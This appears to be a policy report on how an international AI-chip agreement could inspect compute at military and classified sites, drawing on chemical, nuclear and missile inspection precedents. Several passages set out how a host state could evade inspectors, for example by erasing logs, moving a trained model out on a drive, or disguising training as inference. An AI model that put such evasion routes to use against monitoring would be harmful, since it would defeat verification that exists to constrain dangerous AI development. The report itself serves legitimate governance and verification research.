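The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 1997, about a month after the convention took effect, its inspectors visited the Army's chemical weapons destruction plant near Tooele, Utah, and Blue Grass in Kentucky.

International inspectors visited Blue Grass for 26 years. In the 25th inspection of the stockpile, in April 2021, a team accounted for every chemical weapon in storage, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*. Inspectors compared the shipping documents with the inventory to check that weapons leaving storage had gone to the destruction plant. They could also tag particular munitions for sampling, according to the U.S. Army's *BGCA treaty office keeps nation in compliance*.

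The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) escorted the inspectors. Inspections continued during the pandemic, when inspectors quarantined for 14 days at a nearby hotel before entering the site, according to DTRA. The Army destroyed the last weapon on July 7, 2023, and inspectors confirmed on August 9 that none remained, the local paper reported in *Chemical Weapons Convention inspection a success*.

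The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to monitor destruction plants while they operate. The US Army finished destroying its chemical weapons stockpiles at Pine Bluff in 2010 and near Tooele in 2012. OPCW's *Report of the Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2013) lists both stockpiles as destroyed.

| Host site | What inspectors checked | When | What limited their access |
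|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (Y-12) | Surplus enriched uranium | Until April 2009 | Only a storage vault was on the list |
| Portsmouth | Dilution of enriched uranium | December 1997 to October 1998 | Agreed checks on cylinders, pipes and valves |
| Savannah River (K-Area) | Surplus plutonium | Since about 2002 | Only one storage area was on the list |
| Blue Grass | Chemical weapons and shipping records | June 1997 to August 2023 | American escorts, chemical weapons areas only |
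| Pine Bluff | Destruction of chemical weapons | Finished in 2010 | Chemical weapons areas only |
| Tooele | Destruction of chemical weapons | June 1997 to 2012 | Chemical weapons areas only |

This record shows that American weapons sites can admit foreign inspectors routinely for many years. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for AI. In every case in the table, the United States was giving up the material and wanted other countries to see it do so. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations noted that all IAEA inspections in the country since 1993 had taken place at American request. A government that was still using its AI chips and hoped to stay ahead with them would have much less reason to invite inspectors.

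### What the law lets a host refuse

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had been secretly pursuing nuclear weapons, partly at sites near declared facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a country declares more of its nuclear activity and opens more places to inspectors. The United States signed its own version in 1998, which took effect in 2009.

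The American version contains a national security exclusion, which lets the United States refuse any inspection that would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance". The United States alone decides which activities those are, and in practice the department responsible for the site decides. The Senate committee recorded that the government would also use the exclusion to stop inspectors from taking environmental samples at current or former weapons production sites. Such samples can reveal traces of past nuclear work.

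Congress wrote a similar rule into law. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain information* bars IAEA inspections under the protocol at any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. K-Area can still receive inspectors, presumably because they go there under the older agreement.

An exclusion like this does little harm to the IAEA's work in the United States, because the country is known to have nuclear weapons and the inspectors are not there to find them. An AI agreement would be different, because inspectors would be looking for the same violation in both countries. If it copied the exclusion, the Energy Department could exempt El Capitan, the Army could exempt its own hall at Fort Bliss, and China could exempt everything at Mianyang, all without having to offer any other evidence.

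*Managed access* is a milder tool. The host may cover secret items, switch them off or route inspectors around them, but it must still answer the inspectors' question. The committee thought it would suit unclassified civil work at an installation that also does national security work, a description that fits a leased campus on an Army base.

The United States and the IAEA agreed on examples of what a host may do. Staff can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment (the list specifically mentions computers), log off computers, or let only one inspector into certain areas. This hinders an inspector little at a nuclear plant, where the uranium is somewhere else in the building, but at a data center the computers are what the inspector has come to see. The existing rules would let a host cover its server cabinets and log off its systems, and the inspector would learn only how many covered cabinets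 there were, so an AI agreement would need its own list.

American law requires government personnel to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. It also requires the president to have counterintelligence risks assessed at least every five years. Both rules would be easy to extend to AI inspectors.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the IAEA's agreement with the United States. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection of any suspected site, declared or not. Military bases are included, and there is no national security exclusion. Only the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, can block a request, and it must do so by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

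The inspected state can slow the team down, however. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the deadlines below for an undeclared site. They are measured from the team's arrival at an airport or other agreed entry point.

| Time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
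| 12 hours after | It starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after | It accepts the boundary the other state requested or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after | It brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after | It lets the team inside |

The 108 hours include 36 for reaching the boundary and up to 72 for negotiating where it should be. If the two sides still disagree after that, the host's proposed boundary applies. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

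While the argument continues, inspectors can work in a strip up to 50 meters wide along the outside of the boundary. They can take air and soil samples, photograph the traffic and look inside departing vehicles, subject to managed access. They may not search people or private cars. Once inside, they negotiate access to each building. The host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it covers is not a violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

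At most sites that a state has declared, inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours and start work after a briefing of no more than three hours. The total is at most 27 hours, instead of 108. An AI agreement could use the same incentive by giving inspectors the fastest access to declared sites, where the two sides could settle the boundaries in advance.

For chips, even the shorter delay is a problem. Counting the 12 hours of notice, the host of an undeclared site has five days before inspectors come in. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, leaving the operator two days to erase the records. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need two months for the same run, but its operator could save the half-trained model and continue somewhere else. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes. Someone could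 carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, which the convention forbids inspectors to search for.

The chips would be much harder to move. Removing 5,000 H100s means taking out 625 servers with eight chips each. If a truck held 20 servers, that would take more than 30 trucks, which would have to pass the inspectors' cameras. Inspectors using the challenge inspection procedure could therefore tell fairly well whether a site had a large cluster, but would struggle to tell what it had been used for.

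As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have accused each other of violations in that time, but they have preferred to send the OPCW on missions designed for the particular case, as in Syria.

One likely reason for the lack of requests is that the accuser must describe its evidence, which may expose an intelligence source, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Some analysts fear that the threat of inspection stops deterring states if no one uses it. But the threat may also have deterred some states from cheating, which would also explain the lack of requests.

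The organization still trains for such inspections, but many members have neglected the practical arrangements. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named the entry points for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. The procedure's deadlines are measured in hours, and a missing flight clearance or visa could delay inspectors by a whole day.

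### Missile bases and factory gates

The United States and Russia have gone furthest in letting each other inspect sites important to their current defenses. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, each could inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, with up to ten inspections at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and up to eight at places such as storage and repair sites.

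Both sides exchanged lists twice a year, and every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Inspectors visiting a missile base chose one missile, and the host covered its warheads before letting them look inside the opened front. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the number the host had declared for that missile. If the host declared that an object was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

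This procedure let a Russian officer stand a few meters from an American warhead and learn little except that it was there. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The procedure had worked for nine years, but it depended on both governments wanting to continue it.

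The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 stationed inspectors permanently at two missile plants. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, at a factory in Votkinsk. The factory still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and one of its stages looked almost identical to an SS-20 stage from the outside. American inspectors therefore watched the factory gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

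Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant, and they stayed for 13 years, until 2001. The inspectors did not enter the production buildings. They measured vehicles coming out and could look into any big enough to hold a banned missile. At Votkinsk they also used an X-ray machine to examine missiles inside their canisters, and could have a few canisters opened each year. The X-rays caused a dispute in March 1990, when Soviet officials sent several missiles out before the two sides had agreed on how to operate the machine.

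Gate monitoring might suit a new AI campus. Inspectors would have to check much smaller loads, because a server with eight H100s would fit in the back of a car. But they could search a random sample of vehicles rather than every one. If they searched one truck in ten, and a host needed 31 trucks to bring in 5,000 undeclared H100s, they would have about a 4 percent chance of missing all 31. On a busy base, that rate might still mean dozens of searches a day, many involving military cargo. The monitoring would also have to start before the first chips arrived.

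### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Other inspections have taken place under pressure, at sites that the host wanted to keep closed.

After the 1991 war, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. By early 1998 Iraq was refusing to let UN inspectors into eight "presidential sites" with more than 1,000 buildings in total. The United States threatened air strikes. In February, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise in Baghdad under which senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors to these sites.

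In late March and early April, the inspectors visited the sites and found no banned weapons. Many of the buildings were almost empty, though, and outside Baghdad there were no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the buildings in case of bombing. This was plausible, but with the buildings cleared, the inspectors could not tell what had been there a month or two earlier. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. Its resistance in 1998 was therefore poor evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refused to open an AI site might also have reasons other than hiding banned work.

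In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that a large excavation under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, would hold a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea at first asked for $300 million to allow a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to admit an American team. The United States promised food aid and help with growing potatoes, but insisted that this was not payment for the visit.

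The team spent several days at the site in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels. It concluded that there was no reactor or plutonium plant and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor. A second visit a year later found no important changes. The Americans never established what the tunnels were for, but they got a useful answer to their main question even after months of delay, because nobody can remove a reactor hall from a mountain or disguise its shape.

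The IAEA suspected that Iranian engineers had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a steel chamber at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. It asked to visit the building in early 2012, but Iran refused for more than three years. During that time, satellite pictures showed workers demolishing structures, removing soil and laying asphalt around the building.

In September 2015, as part of the wider nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on an unusual form of managed access. Iranian technicians took the samples themselves while the IAEA watched on cameras. Critics complained that Iran was inspecting itself. The agency's director general then briefly visited the building, which was empty and recently renovated. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything. The agency reported that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been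 a chemical store, and that Iran's alterations there had seriously weakened the agency's ability to verify this.

| Site | Wait for access | Main limit on inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi presidential sites, 1998 | A few months | Diplomats accompanied them | No weapons found in largely empty buildings |
| Kumchang-ri, 1999 | About nine months | A negotiated visit by a single team | No reactor; purpose unknown |
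| Parchin, 2015 | More than three years | Iranians took the samples | Two uranium particles; no firm conclusion |

A data center would fall between Kumchang-ri and Parchin in how much inspectors could learn from it after it was emptied. They would still find heavy power cables, cooling pipes and perhaps a substation, and could estimate how large a cluster the building once supported. But computing leaves no trace comparable to a uranium particle, so once the operator had erased the drives and replaced the chips, floor samples would not show whether it had trained a model there.

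### From missiles to chips

Governments tolerated the successful inspections partly because each side got something similar in return. The United States let Russian inspectors visit its missile bases in exchange for visits to Russian ones. The inspections in Iraq, North Korea and Iran were one-sided, and each needed a threat, a reward or a larger bargain. An agreement between the United States and China could be reciprocal, although the two countries would give up different amounts of secrecy.

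It also helped that inspectors were counting objects. Chips can be counted just as missiles can, and there are enough of them for sampling to work well. One of the 472-megawatt buildings planned in Ohio could hold about 45,000 servers with eight H100s each. If the host had misdescribed 1 percent of them, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They could do this with everything covered except the part of the server that shows the number and type of chips.

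The inspectors also asked narrow questions. Under New START, they asked how many warheads a missile carried but not where it was aimed. In 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop pointing missiles at each other's countries, but neither side could verify this because crews could restore the old targets within minutes. That agreement was a friendly gesture, while the treaties that mattered limited numbers of weapons. A limit on how many AI chips a country has would be like New START, while a rule about what those chips may compute would be more like the 1994 agreement.

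One way to do better would be for an AI operator to keep its chip logs on a sealed computer like the one at Portsmouth, without knowing which entries inspectors would check. On a site with 100,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 0.8 percent of a year's chip-hours. If the operator had disguised those hours as other work, inspectors who checked about 370 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry.

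Inspectors would also need some way to recognize a false declaration. Aronson and Gordon's method requires that the operator be unable to change an item after inspectors choose it and before they check it. A uranium cylinder is still there to be weighed, but an hour of computing is already over, so the operator would have to keep the code and data ready for a re-run for an agreed period, much as the Portsmouth plant had to leave its cylinders connected. OpenAI might accept that in Ohio if the inspectors could protect its trade secrets. It would be harder to accept at El Capitan, where the code and data would include nuclear weapon designs.

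## Inspection rules proposed for AI chips at secret sites

An agreement on AI chips could keep AI data centers away from secret sites, have them inspected there under special rules, or exempt military computers from inspection. Researchers have proposed the first two options. Nobody appears to have published a detailed case for the third, although many armed forces would probably prefer it.

### Move, inspect or exempt

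Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers at sensitive military facilities, because inspecting chips, or even tracking them, becomes much harder if inspectors might learn military secrets. They rate a rule against this as highly feasible and think it would take one to two years to put in place.

This advice dates from 2024, before the United States began offering bases and nuclear sites to developers. The rule would still be easy to apply at the nine bases in the Army's current offer, where no developer has built anything yet. But it does not settle what to do about computers that armed forces and weapons laboratories run for themselves, such as El Capitan, which would need a classified building wherever it stood.

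*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the second position. Aaron Scher is an author of both works, which come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit.

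Article VII of the draft sets out how inspectors would check what the chips are doing. Declared facilities would have continuous on-site monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Facilities that matter more to national security could have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. If the checks could not give enough assurance, the host would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would continue to confirm that the chips were off.

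These provisions currently conflict. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring has security holes, so verification would probably require either having inspectors on site or switching the chips off. A secret site that refused inspectors today would therefore have to shut down its AI chips until better monitoring devices existed.

Article IV would require American and Chinese inspectors to be on site to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, after the host had reported its code and data. A weapons laboratory could hardly agree to that, so its classified enclave could train only very small models unless the treaty's technical body granted it an exception.

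Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies and militaries "may not want any monitoring" of their data centers, some of which have nothing to do with AI. A government might sign an agreement only if it exempted its weapons computers, and an agreement with that exemption could still cover most of the world's AI chips. Such exemptions also have precedents, such as the national security exclusion in the American agreement with the IAEA.

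One objection to exempting some computers from inspection is that a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would use them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational cheater picks the place where detection is least likely, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part. Cheating in an exempt building would have almost no chance of being detected. Scher and colleagues also insist that someone must check military data centers, though they admit that gentler rules for some sites could make the agreement look unfair.

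### Counting and watching the chips

Several researchers hope better tools will make this choice easier. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined how states could verify several possible agreements. According to a summary by IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the work, they made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Most of these tools are still at an early stage, but counting chips requires no new technology.

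So that inspectors can count its AI chips, the host first gives them a register of each chip's type, location and serial number. The inspectors choose some cabinets at random, and staff uncover just enough of the servers to show the serial numbers. The host must explain any chip that is missing from the register and any entry that has no matching chip.

A full register from a weapons laboratory would show how much computing it has and perhaps who supplied it. Scher and Thiergart describe *cryptographic escrow*, a way to reveal less. The host encrypts each entry separately and gives inspectors the encrypted register at the start. When inspectors choose a cabinet, the host decrypts only the entries for that cabinet. It cannot change the other entries unnoticed, because the inspectors already hold an encrypted copy.

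Inspectors can only count chips in rooms they know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest adopting the IAEA practice of comparing a building with its plans, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms. This would work well in Ohio, where most of the campus is still unbuilt, but would be harder in an old laboratory building whose plans are secret.

Cameras and seals would show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Inspectors would point cameras at the cabinets and doors, seal the cabinets, and check for broken seals or gaps in the recordings when they returned. The method is well tested at nuclear plants, where the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Data centers commonly have their own security cameras, though the footage does not normally go to a foreign government.

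A camera inside a classified enclave could reveal who works there, when they come in and what is on their screens. The host could limit this by agreeing on the camera angles and keeping the footage on site. The host would also worry that the camera contained a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend using simple devices whose design both sides have examined, and taking random samples apart. For example, inspectors could bring ten identical cameras and let the host choose five to dismantle before the rest are installed.

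Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the cameras should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering must leave evidence. This is much easier to achieve than making them tamper-proof, but it helps only if inspectors can return to check for that evidence.

### Measuring from outside the chips

Inspectors need other tools to find out what the chips are doing. One is a *network tap*, a device on a cable that copies some of the data passing through it. The operator declares each job, the tap records random samples of the traffic between servers, and a computer trusted by both sides then checks whether the declared job would have produced that traffic.

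A tap is probably the most intrusive of these devices, because it copies the data itself, which might include part of an AI model or a weapons simulation. The host could insist that the tap have no internet connection and that the trusted computer release only a very short verdict. If the traffic is encrypted, the host would also have to share the key with the device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think the best version would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the AI chips. They list only modest funding for related devices, including $4.1 million in 2024.

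Limiting the network's speed would reveal much less than tapping the network. Scher and Thiergart's plan would divide chips into small groups, with perhaps 1 megabit per second between groups and 400 gigabits per second or more inside each group. In a common training method, the groups must repeatedly exchange a correction for every number in the model. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion numbers, so each exchange would involve about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number. That would take 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 75 days at 1 megabit per second.

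Engineers could compress the corrections to one bit per number, but an exchange would still take almost five days, and a hundred would take more than a year. Large training runs normally need many thousands of exchanges, though researchers are developing methods that need fewer.

Besides checking the cables, inspectors might want a metal enclosure around each group of chips to block hidden radio links. The limit on communication between groups would suit an Army hall that only runs trained models, but not El Capitan, because large physics simulations need fast links between thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart expect the limit to require only minor changes to existing equipment, but governments have not yet tried it as a treaty measure.

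Sensors on individual servers or cabinets would track power use more precisely than a building's main meter. Extra power use or an unusually slow job might mean the chips were also doing something else.

Detailed power readings could show when a weapons laboratory was busy and perhaps what kind of calculation it was running. The host could keep the readings in a sealed computer that released only a daily result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think small margins of error may require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them worldwide. One sensor per cabinet would be cheaper but less precise.

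The evidence that such readings can identify training is promising but limited. Ansari cites programs that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power, network traffic and chip activity. The operators in those tests were not trying to fool the programs, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against operators who are. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for power readings alone.

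Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could slow its training by 20 percent to make it look like inference. They propose that an inspector review the code once while recording the chips' power use, and afterwards check only that the pattern of power use stays the same. An AI company might allow a single review of its code, but a weapons laboratory would find even that difficult.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a lighter check in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies too late may be busy with undeclared training, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. To use this check in a classified enclave, the host would have to let an outside message reach the chips, which its security rules might forbid.

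### Re-running declared work

Re-running part of a job would give inspectors much better evidence of what the chips did. It would work roughly like this:

1. During a training run, the operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records the code and data used in between.
2. The operator gives inspectors a short code, called a hash, for each record. The hash does not reveal the record but would no longer match it if anyone changed it.
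3. The inspectors choose a few intervals at random.
4. A trusted computer loads the copy from the start of each interval, repeats the work and compares the result with the next copy.
5. The computer reports only whether they match.

The computer in the fourth step would hold the host's most valuable secrets, and nobody has yet built one that rival states would trust with them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest dividing control of it between the inspectors and the host. The inspectors would supply and guard the chips so that they could trust the results. The host would control the space around the chips, block radio signals, monitor the cables and search people for storage devices as they left.

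Each answer, match or mismatch, is one bit of information. If the computer gave a thousand answers a year, it could release at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it this way.

That protection is weaker for nuclear secrets because they can be short. A few important dimensions of a warhead would fit into 125 bytes. A laboratory would therefore want to approve the exact questions and might refuse to load weapons code onto foreign-supplied chips.

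Human auditors could investigate an odd result more flexibly than a fixed program, but they would remember what they saw. Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite Harack and colleagues for the unusual idea of using volunteers and physically isolating them. Another option is an AI auditor whose memory both sides erase afterwards, though either government might suspect the other of tampering with the auditor.

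In the one relevant trial so far, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the software group OpenMined piloted confidential safety tests using a chip feature that lets parties combine private data only for an agreed purpose. The trial showed that cooperative partners can run such tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the feature. They also warn that re-running a computation may reproduce its result only approximately, and that an operator might forge records that pass this check.

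For a weapons computer, it might be simpler to restrict the chips to high-precision arithmetic, which physics simulations typically need and AI training does not. Article VII would let the treaty's technical body impose such a restriction. At the high-precision speed El Capitan reached in its ranking test, 10²⁵ operations would take at least 66 days instead of about six, but El Capitan could still pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a week. The restriction would have to be built into the hardware, because the host could presumably reverse a software setting.

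### Challenge inspections and informants

The other tools mostly apply to sites that a state has declared. Under Article X of the draft, a government with credible evidence about an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval, compared with the 108 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for undeclared sites. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.

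Removing the servers from an enclave with 15,000 H100s would take nearly 100 trucks, so the host could not easily hide them in a day. The right to inspect people, which the chemical weapons rules do not give inspectors, might also catch someone carrying a model out on a small drive. Inspectors could not stop the host from sending the model out through a cable.

Because the inspectors might see almost anything on the site, the draft would require both the accuser and the host to approve the team, and would let the team report only what was relevant to the treaty. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

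The draft has a serious weakness, however, because it would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own bases. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping one takes a three-quarters vote. Nobody has tested the draft's procedure.

Informants may be more useful than most devices in the near term. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider whistleblower programs among the methods closest to ready. They suggest regular private meetings at which inspectors ask employees a few agreed questions, such as whether anyone has trained a model above the limit in a particular building. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports and would require countries to offer whistleblowers asylum.

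Inspectors' interviews with workers would be more useful on a leased campus with thousands of workers than in an enclave with a few carefully vetted ones. An American with a Q clearance who answered a foreign inspector's questions about classified work could face prison unless Congress changed the law.

### A 1-gigawatt campus and a 20-megawatt enclave

Suppose a military base has a 1-gigawatt leased campus and a separate 20-megawatt classified enclave. The campus could run about 770,000 H100s. The host says the enclave has 5,000 H100s, which would use 6.5 megawatts, and that ordinary servers use the rest of the power. If H100s used all 20 megawatts, the enclave would have about 15,000 of them.

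If inspectors could measure only the whole site's power, and only to within 1 percent, the error of about 10 megawatts would be enough to power 7,700 H100s. A separate meter on the enclave would solve that problem but would not show how the enclave's 20 megawatts were divided among its machines. The table shows what inspectors could conclude under each position with the tools available in December 2026.

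| Position | Leased campus | Does the enclave have AI chips? | How many? | What are they doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI away from the base | Inspected at another location | It should have none, but someone must check | Up to 15,000 if nobody can enter | Unknown if any remain |
| Inspect under special rules | Chips counted, logs partly checked | Yes | About 5,000, if the count supports the declaration | Unknown, unless they are off |
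| Exempt military computers | Chips counted, logs partly checked | Only the host's word | Up to 15,000 if there is a separate meter | Unknown |

Keeping AI off the base would make it easier to inspect the campus, which uses 98 percent of the power. It would help less with the enclave. The host would have to remove the enclave's 5,000 AI chips, and inspectors would want proof that only ordinary servers remained. To get that proof, they would need access to a secret building, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

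Special rules would let inspectors verify the number of chips fairly well. They could count covered cabinets, check a random sample and leave a camera at the door. The tools for checking how the host uses the chips are not ready, so Article VII would require the host to switch the chips off. Inspectors could confirm this by unplugging and sealing the AI cabinets while the ordinary servers kept running.

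The United States would be very unlikely to switch off the computers that maintain its warheads, and China would presumably react the same way. A more realistic compromise would be to fix the enclave at 5,000 chips, check the number regularly, and accept that outsiders won't know what the chips are used for.

Whether that would be tolerable depends on the agreement's limit. The next table shows how long the enclave would take to reach various limits under the earlier assumptions.

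| Limit on a training run | With the declared 5,000 H100s | With 15,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 months | 19 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 19 months | 6 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16 years | 5 years |

An exempt enclave of this size would make the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP meaningless. It would do little harm to an agreement that only restricted runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, since such a run would take five years and few governments would wait that long. But a country with ten such enclaves could finish in about six months if it could train one model across all of them. An agreement with an exemption would therefore need to cap the total power of exempt buildings as well as the power of each one.

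The exemption would also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The enclave could train it in just over three weeks with its original chips. This is one reason the draft would restrict AI research as well as computing.

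If an exemption applied to any building a government called military, the host could classify the whole campus and remove all 770,000 chips from inspection. An exemption limited in megawatts would be harder to abuse than one based on ownership or secrecy.

### How host sites could help

Host sites could be easier to inspect because there are few of them and foreign governments already know where most are. Scher and Thiergart favor concentrating AI chips in fewer places because each location needs monitoring and security. The draft treaty would require such concentration, and suggests that every cluster should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. Most of the American bases on offer could probably meet that condition.

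Guards and fences would also make it harder for thieves to take chips or for outsiders to damage inspectors' equipment. But the guards work for the host, which is the party under inspection, so their gate records would be useful only if inspectors could check them against footage from their own cameras or the results of their own searches.

Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and accepted the risk of having inspectors near secrets. Baker argues that similar worries about AI could become manageable, but only if researchers first develop secure and private ways to inspect chips.

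Baker also found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their more important long-range ones. A leased campus could be a similar starting point, since inspectors could practice counting chips there before anyone asked to enter an enclave. But the IAEA's early system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Likewise, good access to a few famous bases would not show that a country had no chips elsewhere.

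A host site could be a good place for inspections if the AI campus were at its edge, with its own gate and power meter and no classified hall. Inspectors could then verify the number of chips about as well as at an ordinary commercial site, and the tenant could let them check its logs without involving the military. Much of the Ohio campus may end up close to this arrangement. The Army could offer it too, but for the nine bases it prefers an isolated campus for Top Secret work, where inspectors would lose most of these advantages.
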